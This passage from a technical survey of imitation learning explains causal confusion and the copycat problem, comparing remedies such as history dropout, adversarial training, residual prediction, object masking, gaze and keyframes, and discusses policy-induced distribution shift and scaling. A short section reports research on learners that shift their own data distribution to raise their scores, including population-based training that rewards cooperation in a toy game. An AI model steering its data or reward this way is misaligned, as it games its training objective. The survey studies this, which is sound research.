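The fourth view is the most optimistic about learning from recordings. It holds that the camera history often contains what a policy needs and that a network could learn to use it, but that training first settles on repeating the last action because this is right on almost every frame and much easier to learn. If this is correct, it is enough to change the training to discourage copying, and nobody has to question an expert or let the learner drive. The view does not cover cases where the history leaves out what the expert knew. For those cases, Ortega and colleagues concluded that recordings alone are not enough.

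### When copying beats a good policy

In 2021, Wen and colleagues reduced the argument to a comparison of two errors. Let c be the share of recorded frames where the expert's earlier actions do not predict the current one, and count each such frame as an error of 1. A policy that only copies then has an average error of c. Let e be the average error, on the same recordings, of the policy that would earn the most reward. Training prefers copying if

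e > c

The good policy's error is rarely zero, because demonstrations are noisy and optimization is imperfect. The copying policy's error can be very small, because the expert's action often barely changes from one frame to the next. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured this change in CARLA100, the 100 hours of simulated driving from Codevilla and colleagues' study. The squared change was below 0.001 on 68.8% of frames, and reached 0.1 on only 9.0%.

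Wen and colleagues admit that the argument is not rigorous, because some third policy might drive better than copying and also predict the expert better. In the hazard example, where e is 10% and c is 5%, no rule based on the sensor and the previous action predicts better than copying, so even perfect training would produce a copier. But if a camera clearly shows the traffic light, a policy that uses the light can be right on the frames where copying fails. Copying is a shortcut in the strict sense only when the clone has missed a more accurate policy like this one.

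### Recovering the last action from images

A clone can copy the previous action without being given it, because two successive camera frames show how the vehicle was moving, as they would have for the off-road truck. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem and expected it wherever an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observation history.

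They tested this on six simulated robots and gave the clones only joint positions. One such observation does not show how fast a joint is moving, so each clone received two. After training, they used a second network to predict the previous action from the current action and the internal features of the clone for Hopper, the one-legged robot. Its squared error was 0.38 thousandths, compared with 5.00 thousandths when it received only the current action. The clone had inferred the previous action from the two observations and encoded it in its features.

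The clones' behavior was also more repetitive than the expert's. Wen and colleagues trained a network to predict each action from the previous nine. On Hopper, its error was 0.00860 for the expert's runs and 0.00107 for the clone's. The other five robots showed the same pattern, and the clones whose predictability had risen most above the expert's tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. Some of the extra predictability may be harmless smoothing, since a network trained on squared error averages out any randomness in the expert's actions. But a clone controlling the two-legged Walker2d kept the robot's right knee extended until it fell over, and some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

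Even so, the second observation improved the average reward on five of the six robots. Copying can therefore limit a clone's performance even when the history helps overall, and comparing that clone with a single-observation clone would not reveal the problem.

### Hiding past motion

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at the self-driving car company Waymo, proposed one of the first remedies in *ChauffeurNet*. They trained a network on 30 million examples from about 60 days of real driving. Its input was an overhead drawing of the road, the traffic lights and nearby vehicles, with a trail of dots marking the car's own past positions. Such a network can simply extend the trail. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only when the dots show the car already slowing down, and then it would never begin to slow down by itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore erased every dot except the current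 position in half of the training examples, so that the network had to predict the driver's behavior from the rest of the drawing.

This method, known as history dropout, cannot help if copying the previous action gives the best prediction. In the hazard example, an ideal clone would follow the sensor when the previous action was hidden and copy that action when it was visible. The previous action is always visible on the road, so the clone would always copy it there. Dropout can help only by changing which features an imperfectly trained network relies on.

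Bansal and colleagues treated drift as a separate problem. Their imitation-only network got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. They then shifted the middle of some recorded paths by up to half a meter, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back, much as Pomerleau had shifted camera images. After training on these examples with added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, the network drove a real car.

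History dropout helped little in later comparisons. On five of the six simulated robots, it got less reward than ordinary behavioral cloning with two observations. Wen and colleagues suggest that it works best when the nuisance is confined to one input, whereas here information about the previous action was spread across the whole earlier observation.

### Removing the last action from the features

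In 2020, Wen and colleagues used adversarial training to discourage copying. An encoder turns the observations into features, and a decoder uses them to predict the expert's current action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the same features, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

Removing every trace of the previous action would go too far. If the driver is braking now and was braking a moment ago, features that reveal the first fact also reveal the second. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the current action as an extra input. The encoder then loses nothing by keeping information that the two actions share, and the penalty falls only on what else the features reveal about the previous one. The encoder and decoder minimize

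(error on aₜ) + λ · (information in the features) − α · (adversary's error on aₜ₋₁)

while the adversary reduces its own error. The middle term is an *information bottleneck*, which charges the encoder for every bit it passes on, and λ and α set the strength of the two penalties. The table shows average rewards.

| Method | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, one observation | 1,300 | 275 | 363 | −38 |
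| Clone, two observations | 1,750 | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| History dropout | 830 | 223 | 283 | 406 |
| Adversary and bottleneck | 2,150 | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 2,240 | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 2,348 | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The gains are large for a method that uses only recordings. Their cause is less certain, because the bottleneck raised HalfCheetah's score to 1,260 and Ant's to 2,030 even without an adversary.

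The Hopper results also show that held-out error can be a very poor guide to reward. The clone trained with the adversary but no bottleneck had more than ten times the held-out error of the ordinary clone (0.00948 against 0.00089), but it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Its policy was worse by the measure the ordinary clone was trained on, so poor optimization does not explain why ordinary training didn't find it.

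Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the observations were images. In their 2021 tests on images of HalfCheetah, the adversary lowered the average reward from 615 to 270.

### More weight on the moments of change

The inequality e > c suggests making c larger. Wen and colleagues did this in 2021 by giving extra weight to the frames where copying fails. They first trained a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone. Its large errors were likely to fall on frames where something happened, such as a light turning green. They then trained the main network on the full observations, with a larger penalty for errors on those frames. The extra step took less than 15 minutes even on their largest dataset.

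The hazard example shows why this works and how it can go wrong. In a thousand recorded steps, the sensor and the previous action disagree 140 times. The previous action is right in 95 of these cases and the sensor in 45. If each step where the expert changes action counts w times, the sensor becomes the better guide once w exceeds 95/45, or about 2.1. Of the remaining steps, both inputs are right in 855 and wrong in 5, so once w exceeds 171, the best predictor does the opposite of what the inputs indicate when they agree. Wen and colleagues found a similar limit when a car trained with very large weights sometimes failed to stay in its lane. They also warn that the method could give large weights to frames where the expert's recorded action is just noise.

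They tested the method in CARLA's densest traffic, with and without the car's own speed as an input. The table shows the percentage of episodes completed.

| Method | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, one frame | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Clone, frame history | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| History dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| Adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 |
| Extra weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| DAgger, 120,000 queries | 35.2 | 28.3 |

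When the clone was given its speed, the extra weighting only offset the harm from the history, and a single frame worked about as well. Wen and colleagues think speed was the main thing missing from a single image in this benchmark. Without the speed reading, the clone needed the history, and the weighting added 11 percentage points.

The tests without speed also provide the best evidence for a shortcut in the strict sense. The clone trained with extra weights had a lower error than the ordinary clone on both training and held-out data, even when every frame counted equally. The ordinary clone had trained on that equal-weight error, so ordinary training had failed to find a more accurate policy that was available. When the clones were given the speed, the weighted clone's overall held-out error was slightly higher than the ordinary clone's, so this explanation does not fit every case.

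### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues designed a two-stream network to try to keep out the previous action. The memory stream takes the frame history and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, or *residual*, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The policy stream takes only the current frame and the memory stream's features, mₜ, and predicts the action itself. A barrier stops the policy stream's training signal from reaching the memory stream, which would otherwise learn to pass on the previous action.

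The aim is for mₜ to contain as much information as possible about the current action beyond what the previous one already gives. This quantity is the conditional mutual information I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁), which is hard to maximize directly, but Chuang and colleagues prove that

I(mₜ; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | mₜ)

where H measures uncertainty. Once the previous action is known, being uncertain about the current action is the same as being uncertain about the change, and learning aₜ₋₁ in addition to mₜ can only reduce that uncertainty. The first term on the right does not depend on the network. Training the memory stream to predict the change reduces the second term and so raises the lower bound.

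In dense CARLA traffic, with no speed reading as input, the method completed 52.0 episodes on average, compared with 34.1 for an ordinary clone with the same history and 41.9 for training that put extra weight on changes. In regular traffic in a town that was not in the training data, the method completed 40.7 episodes and the ordinary clone completed 27.0.

Chuang and colleagues also intervened on the history by replacing all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. They did this at moments when the car was moving and the policy would have kept going. A driver stopped on a clear road should pull away, but the ordinary clone switched to staying put in 40.88% of cases, the clone with extra weight on changes in 22.96%, and the two-stream network in 16.18%.

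In one control experiment, they trained the memory stream to predict the previous action, the information it was supposed to exclude, and the network still completed 47.0 episodes. Most of the improvement over the ordinary clone therefore seems to come from separating the two streams rather than from predicting the change.

### Masking whole objects

The remedies so far require the designer to know that the previous action is the problem. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) proposes OREO, a method that works without this knowledge. OREO first trains a network to compress images using a fixed vocabulary of 512 codes. Image regions that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While training the policy, OREO randomly selects about half of the codes and hides every region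 that has them, so whole objects disappear together. The policy cannot depend on any single object because that object is often missing. Unlike de Haan and colleagues' method, OREO hides nothing after training and does not need to search for the best mask.

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, OREO's mean score was 105.6%, compared with 73.2% for ordinary cloning and 79.0% for ordinary dropout. A few games contributed much of this gain, and the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%. The score rose from 241 to 523 in Enduro but fell from 292 to 181 in Asterix. OREO hides objects at random, without distinguishing the ones that matter from the ones that don't.

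The clones in this test saw one frame at a time, so the number printed in the corner of the screen was the only direct record of the previous action. Masking a region can remove that number, but it is less clear how masking would remove an action that shows only in the difference between two frames. Park and colleagues nevertheless report that OREO also helps clones that see several frames.

### Gaze and markers

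More recent methods use human input to identify which parts of the image matter. An early example, *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), used a driver's gaze to set the dropout rate for each part of the network's image features. In a driving simulator, the car went 58.5% farther between infractions than with uniform dropout. But the method needs gaze information when the network is driving as well as in training.

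Banayeeanzade and colleagues removed that requirement in GABRIL. Their gaze map for each frame also marks, more faintly, where the person looked shortly before and after, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things that are about to matter. Across 15 Atari games, GABRIL improved on ordinary cloning by an average of 13.0%, the same as OREO. With the previous action on the screen, GABRIL's gain was 27.1% and OREO's was 11.3%. Combining GABRIL with the earlier gaze-based dropout raised its 27.1% gain to 32.7%. In tests on two games, GABRIL still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the recordings had gaze data.

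The larger gain on the altered games makes sense, because people do not look at a meaningless symbol in the corner. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem, where the misleading information is spread over time.

*CIVIL* uses markers and spoken instructions to address a case that no change to the loss can resolve. Suppose a bowl always stands just to the left of the cup that a robot must pick up. In a linear model, the actions are U = XW, where X contains the recorded inputs and W the weights. Because the bowl's position follows from the cup's, there is some nonzero V with XV = 0, so the weights W + V fit the recordings as well as W. With one set of weights the robot reaches for the cup, and with another it reaches for a spot beside the bowl. A person can resolve this ambiguity by marking the cup, whereas more demonstrations with the same arrangement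 do not help.

In a user study, ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about eleven demonstrations in the ordinary way, or about nine when they also placed markers and described what they were doing. Policies trained on seven minutes of pooled data succeeded in more than 77% of tests when the data included the markers and speech, and in about 40% when it didn't.

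Part of CIVIL's advantage in other tests may come from wider data. In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block only at the left and right of a table. After training on 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL also trained its image encoder on extra labeled pictures of randomly arranged scenes, without any demonstrated actions. These pictures may have shown the block in the middle of the table.

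### When the robot has to remember

In February 2026, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues challenged in *BPP* (Big Picture Policies) the idea that better training objectives are enough. They chose tasks that require memory. In one simulation, a robot enters the code 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change in every episode. The current image does not show how many digits the robot has entered.

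Their basic clone took in past images and predicted a *chunk* of 50 future actions. In simulation it did not collapse as earlier history-based clones had, and they tested whether the long chunks were the reason. They trained a classifier to use the clone's internal features to predict how many buttons had been pressed. With chunks of either 10 or 50 actions, the classifier was accurate on the expert's runs. On the clone's own runs, its error grew 7.2 times with short chunks and 2.9 times with long ones. Shorter chunks also hurt the clone's performance badly, but had little effect on a policy that was told the count.

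The benefit came mainly from what the network learned, not from carrying out long sequences of moves. A clone that learned to predict 50 actions but carried out only 10 before predicting again did much better than one trained to predict only 10. A plausible reason is that repeating the last movement is a good way to predict the next instant but a poor way to predict which button the robot will reach for later. Longer chunks would not help in the hazard example, because when the previous action and the sensor disagree, the previous action is the better evidence about the hazard now, and therefore at any later step.

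Sobol Mark and colleagues then tested what they considered an ideal training aid. They added a loss that trained the image encoder to predict the number of buttons pressed, which the policy needs to remember. The encoder became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven counts. The share of buttons pressed in the right order fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

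Their explanation is *coverage*, or how far the training data include the situations the learner will meet when it acts. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and demonstrations by skilled operators include only a small fraction of them. If a robot misses its grasp three times, its history may match nothing in the recordings, even though the task is still at the same stage. In the recordings, many incidental features of the history reveal that stage. An added loss can make the encoder rely more on those features, which stop revealing the stage when the robot's history no longer resembles an expert's.

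On a real robot that had to move two handfuls of marshmallows into a bowl, the plain history clone sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, and sometimes tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded. It was replaying the order of events in the demonstrations rather than copying its previous action, so removing the last action from its features would not necessarily have stopped this.

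### Keyframes and other regularizers

Sobol Mark and colleagues' remedy changes the policy's inputs. A person first decides which events matter, such as the moment when the robot picks up a mug. About once a second, a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) checks whether each event has just happened. The policy receives the current image and one *keyframe* for each event. Two runs with different numbers of failed grasps can then give the policy the same inputs, so its inputs on the way to completing the task overlap more with those in training. The vision-language model takes a few seconds to answer, so the policy is trained without keyframes from the last three seconds.

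They compared this with *past-token prediction*, an earlier method that trains a history clone to predict its past actions as well as its future ones. The table shows success rates on a real two-armed robot, except for the stacking puzzle, where it shows the average share of the task completed.

| Task | Keyframes | Past-token prediction | Plain history | Current image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
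| Find keys in six drawers | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Swap two mugs | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The average is about 22 percentage points higher than for past-token prediction, a relative gain of nearly 70%. The keyframe policy was the only one to beat the policy that uses just the current image on all four tasks. The keyframe policy and past-token prediction each completed the puzzle in only 2 of 18 attempts.

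These results do not rule out other regularizers. The failed training aid was one loss tested on one simulated task, and it rewarded the encoder for extracting more from expert histories. The adversary, OREO and the residual method are all meant to make the network rely on less, and giving extra weight to changes alters how much each frame counts. Sobol Mark and colleagues tested none of these on their tasks. One regularizer they did test, past-token prediction, raised success on the mugs from 5% to 40%. They argue that it helps when past actions reveal the stage of the task and fails when they do not. In the drawer search, for example, the arm pulls away the same way whether the drawer was empty or the grasp failed.

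Past-token prediction poses another problem for the fourth view. It rewards a network for retaining information about its past actions, which the adversary penalizes, yet each method improved performance on some tasks. Removing information about the previous action is therefore not always the right fix, because that information can help a policy keep track of what it has done even if it can also mislead the policy about what to do next.

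The evidence for coverage is stronger than the failed loss alone would suggest, because the clone with plain history matched the keyframe policy on the mug task when it had enough demonstrations. But the keyframe policy did better than its rivals when trained on the same recordings, so a shortage of data does not fully explain the result. Like de Haan and colleagues' masks, keyframes work by leaving inputs out, but they use a person's knowledge of the task instead of a search. They cannot teach the robot a response that no demonstration contains. In the drawer search, the robot sometimes dropped the keys back into a drawer, which never happened in training, and the keyframes did not help it recover.

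## What kind of distribution shift the learner's policy causes

Researchers give seemingly incompatible descriptions of what changes when a clone takes over from the expert. De Haan and colleagues write that the shift changes how the expert's action relates to nuisance variables, but not how it relates to its true causes. Spencer and colleagues call it covariate shift, which implies that the right action for each input stays the same. Ortega and colleagues hold that an action carries different information when the learner takes it than when the expert does. All three descriptions can be true of the same clone in the same environment, because they refer to different sets of variables.

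General works use different terms too. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses "covariate shift" for the whole process in which a clone's small errors lead it into states the expert rarely visited. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses "policy-induced distribution shift", which specifies the cause of the shift but not what changes.

### Shifts with an outside cause

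Let x be an input and y the right output, which in imitation is the action the expert would take. The usual classification lists three ways in which data can change between training and use:

- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
- In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. During an epidemic more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.
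- In *concept shift*, P(y | x) itself changes.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of covariate shift. If the cameras in different rooms record at different rates, the demonstrations overrepresent some rooms, but the expert still makes the same move from any given spot. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) describes a policy that is moved to another hospital, where the devices are calibrated differently. The same reading may then indicate a different condition, so the right treatment for that reading can change.

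In these examples an outside factor, such as the hospital, determines the distribution. The second hospital exists before anyone trains a model for it, so engineers can collect inputs there in advance. If only P(x) differs, and every input at the new hospital also occurs at the old one, they can correct for the shift by weighting the old examples:

E_new[ℓ] = E_old[(P_new(x)/P_old(x)) · ℓ]

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The target does not depend on the model, so the engineers need to compute the weights only once.

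### When the policy is the cause

In imitation, the factor that determines the distribution is the policy. Let d_π(x) be the average share of steps on which the learner meets input x when policy π acts for T steps:

d_π(x) = (1/T) Σ P(xₜ = x when π acts)

Cloning minimizes the average loss under the expert's distribution, d_π*. The loss that matters when the learner drives is the average of ℓ(π(x), y) under d_π. The policy π affects this average both by choosing the actions and by determining which inputs occur. Nobody can sample from d_π before training π, and any change to π changes d_π. Spencer and colleagues call this a "chicken-or-egg problem".

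Training weights chosen for a fixed target distribution can go out of date as soon as engineers use them, because the retrained policy may visit different states. Suppose a cloned driving policy is too simple to match the expert everywhere, and it drifts toward the left edge of the road. The engineers give more weight to recordings from near the left edge and retrain. The new policy handles the left edge well but drifts to the right, where errors counted for less in the new training.

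This is why Spencer and colleagues' ALICE re-estimates the weights after each round. They also describe avoiding the circularity by training a separate policy for each time step, in order. The inputs at step 50 then depend only on the policies for steps 1 to 49, which are already fixed. But a thousand-step drive would need a thousand policies.

Seo and colleagues prepare the clone for many possible distributions by training it on the one that gives it the largest error. They consider only distributions that some policy could produce, and they penalize those far from the recordings. Without these restrictions, the method could put all the weight on one difficult state. But their goal is to recover the expert's own distribution from biased recordings, and they assume that the expert's action in each state never changes.

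### A perfect sensor and a noisy one

The hazard example, in which the learner sees a sensor reading and the previous action, shows when that assumption holds for the learner's inputs. If the sensor is always right, the right action is to follow it, whatever the previous action was and whoever took it.

A clone may still learn to copy the previous action if its training data contains too few exceptions or it was trained badly. In the expert's recordings, the previous action disagrees with the sensor on 5% of steps. Once the copying clone has been driving for a while, they disagree on 50%. Only how often each input occurs has changed, so this is covariate shift. More data can help because it adds more steps that show copying is wrong.

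Now suppose the sensor is right 90% of the time, as in the original example, and it reports no hazard just after the car was braking. If the expert was driving, the previous action gives odds of 19:1 for a hazard, and the sensor reading multiplies them by 1/9. The result is 19:9, a probability of 0.68. If a copying clone was driving, the braking carries no information about the hazard, so the odds are 1:9, a probability of 0.10. If the driver was a clone that follows the sensor, the probability is different again, because the clone's previous action reflects an earlier sensor reading.

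| Who took the previous action | How often it matches the right action now | Chance of a hazard given "was braking, sensor clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 0.68 |
| Copying clone | 50% | 0.10 |
| Clone that follows the sensor | 86% | 0.41 |

With this input, the best prediction is to brake if the expert took the previous action, and not to brake if either clone did. The input is also more common under the copying clone, at 25% of steps compared with 7% under the expert. The clone has changed what one of its own inputs indicates, while the hazard and the sensor behave as before. This change is the difference between the two posteriors that Swamy and colleagues derived. Recording more of the expert's driving would only make the estimate of 0.68 more precise.

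Bo and Ghassami model a similar problem in hospitals, where the expert acts partly on a hidden state and the learner sees a noisy measurement of it. They show that a clone that uses the measurement can become biased when the measuring process changes, even if the expert's rule stays the same, and that more demonstrations do not remove the bias. In the hazard example, the previous action is in effect a measurement of the earlier hazard, and replacing the expert with a clone changes how that measurement is produced. Bo and Ghassami also point out that using the measurement usually helps when nothing shifts, just as the previous action improves prediction on the expert's recordings.

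### How the choice of variables decides the name

Considered alone, the previous action loses its predictive value whether the sensor is perfect or noisy. After braking, the chance of a hazard is 0.95 if the expert braked but 0.5 if the copying clone did. The perfect sensor does not prevent this, because

P(y | previous action) = Σ P(y | sensor, previous action) · P(sensor | previous action)

where the sum is over the sensor's two readings. With a perfect sensor, the first factor never changes. The second does, because the sensor reports a hazard on 95% of the steps after the expert brakes and on 50% of the steps after the copying clone brakes. A covariate shift in the whole input can therefore change the relation between part of the input and the right action.

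If the variables include the hazard itself, however, the right action given those variables is the same under every policy, even with a noisy sensor. This is because the expert brakes exactly when the hazard is on.

| Variables considered | Perfect sensor | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Previous action alone | Relation to the right action changes | Relation changes |
| Everything the learner sees | Relation stays the same | Relation changes |
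| Everything the learner sees, plus the hazard | Relation stays the same | Relation stays the same |

De Haan and colleagues' statement about nuisance variables corresponds to the top row. Spencer and colleagues define the shift over the state of the world, which corresponds to the bottom row if the state includes the hazard. Ortega and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both consider what a learner should infer from its own limited inputs, which corresponds to the middle row. Specifying the variables resolves the disagreement about whether to call the shift covariate shift.

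### Models that change their own data

Researchers have also studied this kind of feedback outside imitation learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) open with the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. They note that reinforcement learning is a special case because the choice of policy affects which states and actions occur.

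A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that model produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues use biased coins to show that a stable model isn't always optimal. In one numerical version, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ for a coin that leans toward heads, and the coin's true probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ. (Coins that lean toward tails are the mirror image.) The stable value of θ is 0.25, where the prediction and the true probability are both 0.75. But the average squared error is lowest when θ is 1/3, where the model predicts 0.83 and the true probability is 0.77. The error is lower there, even though the model exaggerates, because the larger θ makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

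Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning*, which lowers error on the current data, from *steering*, which moves the data to where error is lower. A clone judged only by how often it disagrees with the expert could steer by parking somewhere the expert would also stay put. Low disagreement in the learner's own states therefore does not always mean good driving.

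Retraining on the data that the current model produces does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data move when the parameters change, γ measures the loss's curvature, and β limits how fast its gradient changes. When a condition fails, retraining can cycle. In one of their examples the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

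A small change in policy can affect the data far more for some policies than for others. In the hazard example with the noisy sensor, a clone that always copies errs on 50% of steps, but following the sensor on a random 5% of steps cuts its error to 36%. A clone that always follows the sensor errs on 10% of steps, and copying on a random 5% of them raises its error only to 10.2%. A single limit such as ε has to hold for the most sensitive policies.

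If the expert labels the data, following the sensor is stable in this example. Copying the previous action is not, because the best predictor on the copying clone's own runs follows the sensor. But if the clone's own actions served as labels, copying would be stable, because the clone's previous action predicts its next one perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never provide evidence against it.

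Recent theory also separates a change in the frequency of inputs from a change in what they predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. It promotes videos with high predictions, so the prediction affects the outcome. The average outcome for a video X is

αf*(X) + βh(X)

where f* is a stable signal such as the video's quality, h is the current prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two influences. Promotion may also change how often each video appears in the data. If every video still appears, this does not affect the best prediction for any of them, so only the influence on the outcome matters. Plain retraining on squared error converges when β lies between −1 and 1, and the final prediction is αf*/(1 − β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is twice the quality signal.

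The hazard example with a perfect sensor is like the change in frequency, since the best action for each input stays the same. The noisy case is like Hardt's platform, except that the platform affects how long people watch, whereas the clone doesn't affect the hazard, only one of the inputs from which it must infer the hazard.

### Accidental shifts and useful ones

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any shift that an algorithm's own behavior causes. If a crash predictor trained in summer is used when it snows, the shift is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause the snow. An auto-induced shift can be a covariate shift or a concept shift. In the paper's simulated news site, showing readers an article changes how likely they are to return (covariate shift) and increases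 their interest in similar articles (concept shift).

Krueger and colleagues focus mainly on learners that cause shifts because doing so improves their scores. A clone trained on fixed recordings has no such incentive, since its actions can't change the recordings. Its latching is an accidental side effect of training. The incentive can arise once training includes the consequences of the learner's actions.

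One test for this used a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward, while having cooperated on the previous step adds 1. The learner was supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it should have defected. A basic learner did, but it often cooperated when the experimenters added *population-based training*, which regularly replaces the weakest learners in a group with copies of the strongest.

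Another learner, trained with Q-learning and no population, failed for a reason that closely resembles causal confusion. It estimated the average reward of each action without observing its previous action. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated one step earlier too, so it credited the current action with a reward that the earlier one had earned. In three of five runs it continued to cooperate about 80% to 90% of the time. The confounder was the learner's own past behavior, so training on its own data did not prevent the confusion.

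### What remains in dispute

Each task needs its own check of whether the learner's inputs are enough to determine the right action. An expert who labels the clone's runs can provide evidence. In the noisy hazard example, the expert brakes on 68% of the recorded steps with the input "was braking, sensor clear" but would brake on only 10% of such steps in the copying clone's runs. That gap would show that the inputs leave something out. The test is harder with camera images because identical images almost never occur. A gap between similar images might come from a hidden cause or from a visible detail that the clone ignored.

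Even when the inputs are sufficient, the demonstrations may not contain the cases that matter. In MountainCar, for example, they never show the car moving fast to the right just after a push to the left. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* calls this non-overlap and distinguishes it from confounding. The right action in such a state has not changed, but the demonstrations do not show it, so de Haan and colleagues' question of which inputs matter remains open.

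The remedies also differ. Changing the clone's inputs changes what it can base its decisions on, while weighting the recordings changes which situations count most in training. No weighting could stop the compass from misleading the clone in the route example, and the proof in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* also covers Seo and colleagues' worst-case method. But leaving out the compass did not prevent drift in the large ant maze, so a clone may need both suitable inputs and a way to recover from its own errors.

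## Whether more data and larger models remove the confusion

Larger networks and datasets have solved many machine learning problems without special methods, and they might also remove causal confusion. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They trained clones on more than 8,300 hours of human play from over 40 video games, including Doom, Minecraft and Need for Speed. Each clone receives the screen image 20 times a second and outputs key presses and mouse movements.

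The model also receives its own earlier actions as input. Clones without this input acted continuously, whereas people hold a direction for several seconds or pause. Yue and colleagues knew that the input could encourage the model to copy its earlier actions, and they saw pronounced confusion with little data. They report that more data, together with a separate small network to decode actions, greatly reduced the confusion.

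### The brake light in a toy network

To study the effect in isolation, Yue and colleagues built a small version of the brake-light story. Each observation records whether an obstacle is present, whether the brake was on one step earlier, and three random numbers. The right action is to brake exactly when there is an obstacle, and the training data show only this behavior. Obstacles last for several steps, so the earlier braking usually gives the same answer. The test compares two observations in which the inputs disagree:

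c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

A network that follows the light has a negative c, and c grows without limit as a network approaches the right rule. All the nonlinear networks came close to that rule, the deeper ones sooner. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the task. This is odd because, with the usual log loss, a linear network is a logistic regression, so gradient descent should eventually find the only rule that fits all the data. Depth therefore seems to affect how fast a network stops using the shortcut rather than whether it can do so.

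This is the perfect-sensor case, since the obstacle is always visible to the network. Both test observations also occur in the training data, whenever an obstacle appears or goes away. Following the light therefore increases the training loss, so more training can correct it. In the noisy-sensor case, a deeper network might only learn the shortcut sooner.

### What the large clones rely on

Nobody can list the right causes of the action in every frame of a commercial game, so Yue and colleagues measured only how much a clone's output depends on the images. They took a recorded sequence, randomly replaced some frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, and left the action history unchanged. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the clone's predictions before and after the swap. A clone that only copied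 its previous action would score zero.

They trained networks of four sizes on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames, and scored each one at the point where its held-out error was lowest. The score generally rose with both size and data, except on the smallest dataset. Held-out error fell as well. For the largest network it followed the curve

L(D) = 1.111 + (k/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames, k is a constant, and an error of 1 would mean perfect prediction. On this curve, doubling the data removes about 15% of the error above 1.111, and removing half of it takes about 19 times as much data. The remaining 1.111 may reflect both randomness in how people play and information that the players had and the clone lacks.

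A high score shows that the clone depends on the images, but not which part of them it uses. De Haan and colleagues' brake light is part of the image, so a clone that braked only when the light was on could score well. A clone that inferred its previous action from successive frames could also score well. The score also kept rising after networks had begun to overfit. At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter network scored higher with 30 million frames than with 500 million.

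The large clones do not confirm the toy result about depth either, because the larger networks were not always deeper. The table gives each network's number of layers and its results in two simple test games.

| Parameters | Layers | Seconds per hovercraft lap | Hits scored minus hits taken in a shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
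| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

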